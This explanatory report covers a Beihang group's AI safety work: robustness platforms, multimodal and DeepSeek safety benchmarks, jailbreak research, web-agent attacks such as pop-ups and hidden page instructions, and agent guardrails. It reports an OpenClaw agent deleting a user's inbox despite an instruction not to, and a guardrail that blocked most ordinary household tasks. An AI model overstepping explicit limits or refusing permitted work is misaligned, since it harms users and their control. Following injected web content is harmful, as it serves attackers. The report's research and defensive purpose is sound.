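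The group's *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, which first appeared in 2021, describes 23 measures. Its experiments used the platform. Some measures assess the test pictures. Neuron coverage, for instance, is the share of a network's neurons that the pictures activate, so a low figure means the test left much of the network unused. Other measures, such as the neuron sensitivity described in the section on defences, assess the model.

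Another measure is how decisively an attack succeeds, since the ordinary attack success rate counts narrow and decisive successes equally. If a model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.50 and the next class 0.48, a slight change in the image could undo the attack. An attack that produces probabilities of 0.97 and 0.02 would probably survive compression or a change in lighting.

More measures don't automatically make a better test. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another, so someone has to decide which matters for the product. A high score also applies only to the attacks the user ran, and a fixed set may not include one adapted to the model's defence.

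The group says Chongming now includes more than 20 adversarial attacks, 19 types of noise, over 30 evaluation algorithms, more than 60 vision models, more than 30 language-processing models and a simulated 3D environment for testing. The public documentation is narrower, since both built-in datasets it lists contain only images. The group may have added the rest later or left it out of the open-source version, which it describes as the core code.

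The group reports that Chongming is part of a platform the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology uses to test AI algorithms, and that Chongming supports evaluations in a scheme where organisations volunteer for tasks the ministry has announced. The group also reports having tested algorithms and systems from 15 leading Chinese AI companies. The work received funding from a national programme for "new-generation" AI.

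The first claim is plausible, partly because Beihang belongs to the same ministry. But no known public statement from the ministry confirms it, and being part of an official platform could mean anything from supplying a few attack programs to running the tests. The claim about companies is even harder to assess because the group doesn't name them, describe the systems or give any results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests found serious faults or whether anyone fixed them.

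Chongming also won an award for excellent open-source projects from OpenI, a Chinese open-source AI community. The award shows that people outside the university knew of the software, but it doesn't confirm the claims about its use. If the DIG Lab planned its early project for OpenI, the award is less independent than it appears.

There is no documented successor to Chongming for large models. The nearest candidate is FlagSafe, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (Zhiyuan) released with Beihang and several other institutions. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) describes a platform for large models that combines attack tests, defences and analysis of models' internal workings. Chongming also covers attacks and defences, but so do most platforms of this kind. Taibo mentions neither Liu's group nor Chongming, and the Beihang researchers involved could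 belong to another laboratory.

### Standards

A test platform measures a model, but a standard or a regulator usually sets the result the model has to reach. The quality standards that the DIG Lab planned in its early project could equally have been formal standards or the lab's own criteria.

Two standards from 2023 are close to the group's field. IEEE 3129 covers robustness testing of image-recognition services, including corrupted images and adversarial attacks. The Chinese national standard GB/T 42888 covers the security assessment of machine-learning algorithms. Liu Xianglong, Aishan Liu and Jiakai Wang have no documented role in drafting these or other standards on evaluating algorithms. Aishan Liu's homepage lists conference and editorial posts but no work on standards.

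The group may still have had a role, since researchers don't always list committee work and a university can contribute under its own name. But the overlap in subject is weak evidence of one, because corruption tests and gradient attacks were common well before 2023 and a drafting committee could have taken them from many other groups.

The group's documented connection with standards is its use of TC260-003, a Chinese document that sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. The group based CNSafe, a set of test questions for language models, on this document. Anyone can write questions from a published document, so this doesn't show that the group helped draft the requirements or that a regulator approved the test.

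## Safety tests of multimodal models, DeepSeek and AI agents

CNSafe is one of several tests for large models that the group has built since 2024. In the vision work, it was easy to judge whether an attack had succeeded, because a road sign or a product has one right label. But a language model's answer to a dangerous question may be harmful, harmless or useless, so the attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the judge.

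### SafeBench and its jury

*SafeBench* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 multimodal models on 2,300 harmful requests, each pairing text with a picture. Newer models have since replaced all 21, so the scores are out of date. The methods are still worth understanding because SafeBench used language models as judges, as do the group's later tests.

To cover more risks than AI companies list in their usage policies, the researchers asked ten language models what kinds of response would be undesirable in real use, and sorted the answers into 23 risk types. The same models then wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each type. GPT-4o scored every request on whether it was feasible, harmful and suitable for a multimodal model, and the researchers kept the top 100 per type. For the pictures, a language model wrote a description, an image generator drew it, and a multimodal model checked the result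 and asked for changes if it didn't match.

A "jury" of five small open models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, judges the answers. Each juror has a persona, such as a wise elder, and first decides on its own whether the answer is safe, gives it a threat score from 0 to 5 and explains why. The jurors then read one another's assessments and may change their own. A majority vote decides the verdict, and the final threat score is the average of the five scores.

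Five volunteers labelled responses to a smaller set of 500 requests, and the jury agreed with them with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the jury and the volunteers each call 30 percent of responses unsafe, they will agree 58 percent of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.89 would then mean they agree on about 95 percent of responses. The other automatic methods the researchers tried agreed less with the volunteers.

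It is less clear how much the discussion helps. The average kappa between a single juror and the final verdict rose from 0.37 before the discussion to 0.61 after it, but the same rise would occur if jurors just switched to the majority's verdict. Comparing the jury's votes with the human labels before and after the discussion would be a better test.

All five jurors were also among the ten models that wrote the requests. A kind of harm that these models don't detect could therefore be missing from the requests and go unnoticed in the answers. Some of the tested models also helped create the test. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini helped write the requests, GPT-4o selected them, and GLM-4V checked the pictures.

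Attack success rates ranged from 0.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 55.1 percent for Qwen2-VL-2B. None of the six commercial models exceeded 3.4 percent. Most of the 15 open models had much higher rates, although the rate for Microsoft's small Phi-3-Vision was 1.2 percent.

The paper makes some errors in reporting these results. The text describes ShareGPT4V, at 38.8 percent, as the least safe open model, but three others have higher ASRs in the table. The paper's safety risk index should run from 0 to 100, with 100 the safest, but the printed formula multiplies the average threat score by 100, which gives a scale from 0 to 500 on which higher means more dangerous. The published values must come from some other formula, perhaps 100 × (1 − average threat score / 5).

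SafeBench's comparison of multimodal models with their underlying language models will probably stay useful longer than its ranking. All but one of the multimodal models had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the language model it was built on. Two of them, Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-V 2.6, shared the same language model but differed in safety. Training a model to handle images can weaken its earlier safety training, and how much depends on the developer.

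A good score on direct requests is also weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks. Qwen-VL-Chat's ASR was 10.4 percent on direct requests and between 50 and 68 percent under three jailbreak methods. The size of the increase is uncertain because the 10.4 percent figure matches the model's score on the full set, while the jailbreak tests used the smaller set.

The group has also published its own jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt* (2024) found that safety training protected models less well against attacks that used both text and images. *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (2024) found that GPT-4o resisted text attacks better than its predecessor, but its audio input created new weaknesses. *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) found that leading models, including reasoning models, often complied with harmful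 requests over the course of a conversation.

### The DeepSeek study

In March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, the group and 360 AI Security Lab, part of a Chinese security company, published a safety test of DeepSeek's models. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares R1 with V3, a chat model that doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers.

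They used CNSafe, which has 3,100 test cases in 31 subcategories, in Chinese and English. Its five main categories follow TC260-003: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services such as medical information. The first category includes risks that most countries would recognise, such as promoting terrorism, and political ones, such as inciting subversion of state power. The ASR therefore partly measures whether a model follows Chinese content rules. The researchers left the fifth category unscored because judging it takes expert knowledge.

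GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers, and people checked a sample. Averaging the four scored categories in the paper's table gives these ASRs:

| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 62.2% |

The paper reports that answers in English were unsafe more often than answers in Chinese, by 3.6 percentage points for V3 and 39.8 for R1 (21.7 on average). R1 was also less safe than V3, by 13.2 points in Chinese and 49.3 in English (31.25 on average).

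Both averages are large mainly because of R1's results in English. V3 was nearly as safe in English as in Chinese. The paper says English was worse in every category, but V3 was slightly safer in English for commercial misconduct (11.2 against 12.4 percent). It is more accurate to say that R1 was much less safe in English than that DeepSeek's models have a general language problem.

Ying and colleagues suggest that R1 is less safe because it shows its reasoning, which gives attackers more to exploit. They point to QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, which had an average ASR of 26.6 percent in the same test. Four Chinese chat models without visible reasoning scored between 3.6 and 18.9 percent.

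This evidence is weak because R1 and V3 also differ in their training. DeepSeek put R1 through several further stages to make it reason, and any of these could have weakened its refusals. Visible reasoning also doesn't explain the difference between languages, because R1 shows its reasoning in Chinese too.

In the study's jailbreak test, the researchers combined 1,000 CNSafe requests with known jailbreak methods, and people read all of the answers from R1 and V3. V3's attack success rate reached 95 to 100 percent in many categories, while R1's was typically 80 to 90 percent in Chinese and 85 to 95 percent in English. If visible reasoning mainly helped attackers, R1 should have had the higher rate. Scoring R1's final answers separately from its reasoning, or testing the same model with its reasoning hidden, would be a fairer test of that explanation.

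Researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom tested the same two models in Chinese, with questions based on the same official requirements. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) found that R1 was worse at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions, getting 71.41 percent right against V3's 84.17 percent. But R1 refused more of the risky questions, 67.60 percent against 59.83 percent, so it wasn't less safe in every respect.

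The two studies also found very different rates of harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues judged none of R1's answers harmful and only 0.43 percent of V3's, far below the group's figures for Chinese. They counted refusals and harmful answers separately, so an answer to a risky question did not necessarily count as harmful. The questions and judges also differed, and a single ASR can't show which of these differences mattered most.

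In the group's tests, V3 compared better with other Chinese models on direct requests than under jailbreak attacks. On direct requests in Chinese, its 9.3 percent was better than the 18.9 percent of ByteDance's Doubao but worse than the results of the other three chat models. Under jailbreaks, Tencent's Hunyuan had an average ASR of 1.9 percent, while V3 almost always failed. Hunyuan is a hosted service, so a filter outside the model may have blocked some of the attacks.

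The results for DeepSeek's multimodal model, DeepSeek-VL2, show another problem with ASR. The model seemed fairly safe, but the researchers found that many of its answers were strings of repeated words or symbols, which the judge counted as safe. Its apparent safety therefore came partly from failing to understand the questions. The image generator Janus-Pro-7B produced unsafe pictures for 43.7 percent of 671 prompts, close to the 39.9 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On sexual content, the rates were 74 percent for Janus-Pro-7B and 47 percent for Stable Diffusion.

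### Agents on the web

An agent can do harm without writing anything offensive, for instance by clicking a button that sends someone's data to a stranger. In October 2025 the group published *SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that use websites. It has 330 tasks on six simulated sites, including a shop, a forum and a code-management site. The group ran nine models on every task, for a total of 2,970 runs.

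In some tasks, a malicious user gives the agent a harmful instruction or a jailbreak. In others, the user is honest but an attacker controls part of the web page. The benchmark scores each run on whether the agent goes along with the attack in its first reasoning, whether it takes an unsafe action, and whether the attacker gets what they wanted. GPT-4o judges the reasoning, people judge the actions, and the outcome is mostly determined from the sites' own records.

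The outcome score is the easiest to trust, because it depends least on anyone's judgement. Averaged over the nine models, the attackers' success rates were:

| Attack | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up windows | 91% | 77–100% |
| Jailbreaks by the user | 58% | 35–80% |
| Deceptive advertisements | 50% | 3–93% |
| Malicious instructions from the user | 40% | 3–63% |
| Distracting page elements | 34% | 23–50% |
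| Instructions hidden in the page | 28% | 0–47% |

Pop-up attacks worked on every model, including GPT-5 (97 percent success rate) and Claude Sonnet 4 (93 percent). Apart from jailbreaks, each attack has only 30 tasks per model, so a single task changes the success rate by 3.3 percentage points, and small differences between models mean little. The results for individual sites are based on five tasks per attack.

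The two models trained specifically to operate graphical interfaces, UI-TARS-1.5 and Aguvis, had the lowest average attack success rates, at 31 and 28 percent. The other seven ranged from 46 to 67 percent. The two may have been less capable rather than more careful, since an agent that is bad at finishing tasks will also fail to finish harmful ones, as DeepSeek-VL2 did with its meaningless answers. Aguvis initially complied with every jailbreak, but the attacker got the intended result in only 35 percent of cases. Testing the agents on harmless versions of the same tasks would help show whether the low rates come from caution or lack of ability.

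As with SafeBench, readers should rely on the table rather than the text. The text describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as comparatively resilient, with an average of 65 percent, but that is the worst result among the five general-purpose models. It also says UI-TARS-1.5 and Aguvis were vulnerable to deceptive advertisements, at 80 and 77 percent, but those are their figures for pop-ups. Both scored 3 percent for advertisements.

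The researchers also tested three of the agents on the real Amazon and Wikipedia sites, with 20 trials per setting. They could test only attacks by the user, since they didn't control the pages. Jailbreaks succeeded in 20 to 60 percent of trials. These results suggest that the weaknesses aren't just products of the simulation, but the test didn't cover pop-ups, which produced the benchmark's most striking result.

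A model's rank on one safety benchmark for AI agents is a poor guide to its rank on another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. W was 0.10, no more agreement than chance would produce. Some disagreement is natural because the four benchmarks cover different risks, but a company choosing a model for an agent shouldn't rely on a single benchmark.

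### OpenClaw

The risks grow when an agent can control a whole computer. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs commands, manages files and uses a browser on its owner's machine. It appeared in late 2025 and had more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by the end of February 2026. The group's March 2026 report sorts OpenClaw's security problems into three layers.

The first layer is the model's own reasoning. In one widely reported case, OpenClaw deleted a user's entire inbox after being told not to delete any emails. The conversation had become too long, so the system compressed it and lost the instruction. The second layer is the software around the model, including plugins that attackers had filled with malware. The third layer covers passwords, permissions and stored data. One flaw in this layer let attackers steal login tokens through a malicious link.

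Ying and colleagues propose a defence with four layers:

1. Clean incoming data, inspect plugins before installation, and run tools in temporary isolated containers.
2. Check whether the agent's whole plan fits its permitted role, since a series of harmless steps can add up to an attack.
3. Compare the agent's stated reasoning with what it does on the computer, and stop it if they don't match.
4. Use records of past incidents and simulated attacks to update the other defences.

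The plan is sensible, and much of it adapts established security practice. But the report describes it as a theoretical blueprint and gives no measurements of how many attacks it would stop, how often it would block legitimate work or how much it would slow the agent down. ClawGuard, the group's software based on the plan, existed only as an early prototype. Much depends on the implementation. For example, the second layer would have prevented the inbox deletion only if it had stored the ban on deleting emails where the compression couldn't affect it.

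In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) at Xidian University and China Unicom ran 205 test cases in 13 categories to measure how OpenClaw and five related products behave under attack. Attempts to gather information about a computer or network succeeded more than 65 percent of the time on average. Such requests are hard to block because administrators make similar ones every day.

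Their most useful comparison used the same model, Kimi K2.5, with different software around it. Attempts to spread to other machines succeeded in 8 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 67 percent on KimiClaw, a service built on OpenClaw. The rate was higher on KimiClaw even though its web interface blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms, which supports the group's argument that keyword filters aren't enough and that security depends on the whole system. But the categories average only about 16 cases each, so the percentages are rough, and the study didn't test the four-layer defence.

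### Defences with measured results

The group has tested other defences for language models and agents. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Autoregressive Reward Guided Representation Editing* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that changes a model's internal signals while it writes, without retraining it. The method finds the direction in which these signals differ between toxic and harmless text. It then creates points between the two and uses them to train a small scoring model, which guides the main model towards harmless wording one step at a time.

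Across eight language models, the method reduced toxicity by 62 percent and text generation time by 48 percent compared with leading earlier methods. The toxicity figure is relative, so it doesn't show how much toxic text remained. Toxic language is only one of the risks that CNSafe and SafeBench cover.

The group's work on robots and other agents that act in physical surroundings began with a benchmark. *AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tested how such agents respond to hazardous instructions. *RoboSafe*, a guardrail by researchers at Beihang, 360 AI Security Lab and four other institutions, followed in December 2025. It uses a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check each action before the agent carries it out.

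One check tests whether an action is safe in the current scene. Turning on a microwave, for example, is normally safe, but not with a fork inside. The guardrail retrieves similar past cases from its memory, then writes a short code test, such as one for whether the agent is holding a sharp object. If the test finds a danger, the guardrail blocks the action. The other check compares recent actions with rules about order and timing, such as a rule that the agent must turn off a stove within two steps of turning it on. If the agent has missed a step, the guardrail inserts it and then lets the agent continue.

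In a household simulator, three unprotected agents carried out an average of 84.1 percent of hazardous tasks. *RoboSafe* reduced this to 4.8 percent, and the best competing method, ThinkSafe, reduced it to 7.6 percent. The gap between the two methods is 2.8 percentage points, or 36.8 percent in relative terms, which matches the paper's headline claim of a 36.8 percent reduction in risk.

RoboSafe's larger advantage is on harmless tasks. Agents completed 89 percent of them with RoboSafe and 96 percent with no guardrail, but only 24 percent with ThinkSafe, which blocked so much ordinary work that it would be of little use in a home.

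The share of long tasks that agents completed safely rose from 8 to 32 percent, so about two thirds still failed. The reported running time was 0.15 seconds with the guardrail and 0.13 without it. This seems too short to include a call to a large model before every action, and may cover only the final check. The guardrail also stopped a real robot arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block on a figure lying below. The researchers presented these as demonstrations and gave no success rate over repeated trials.
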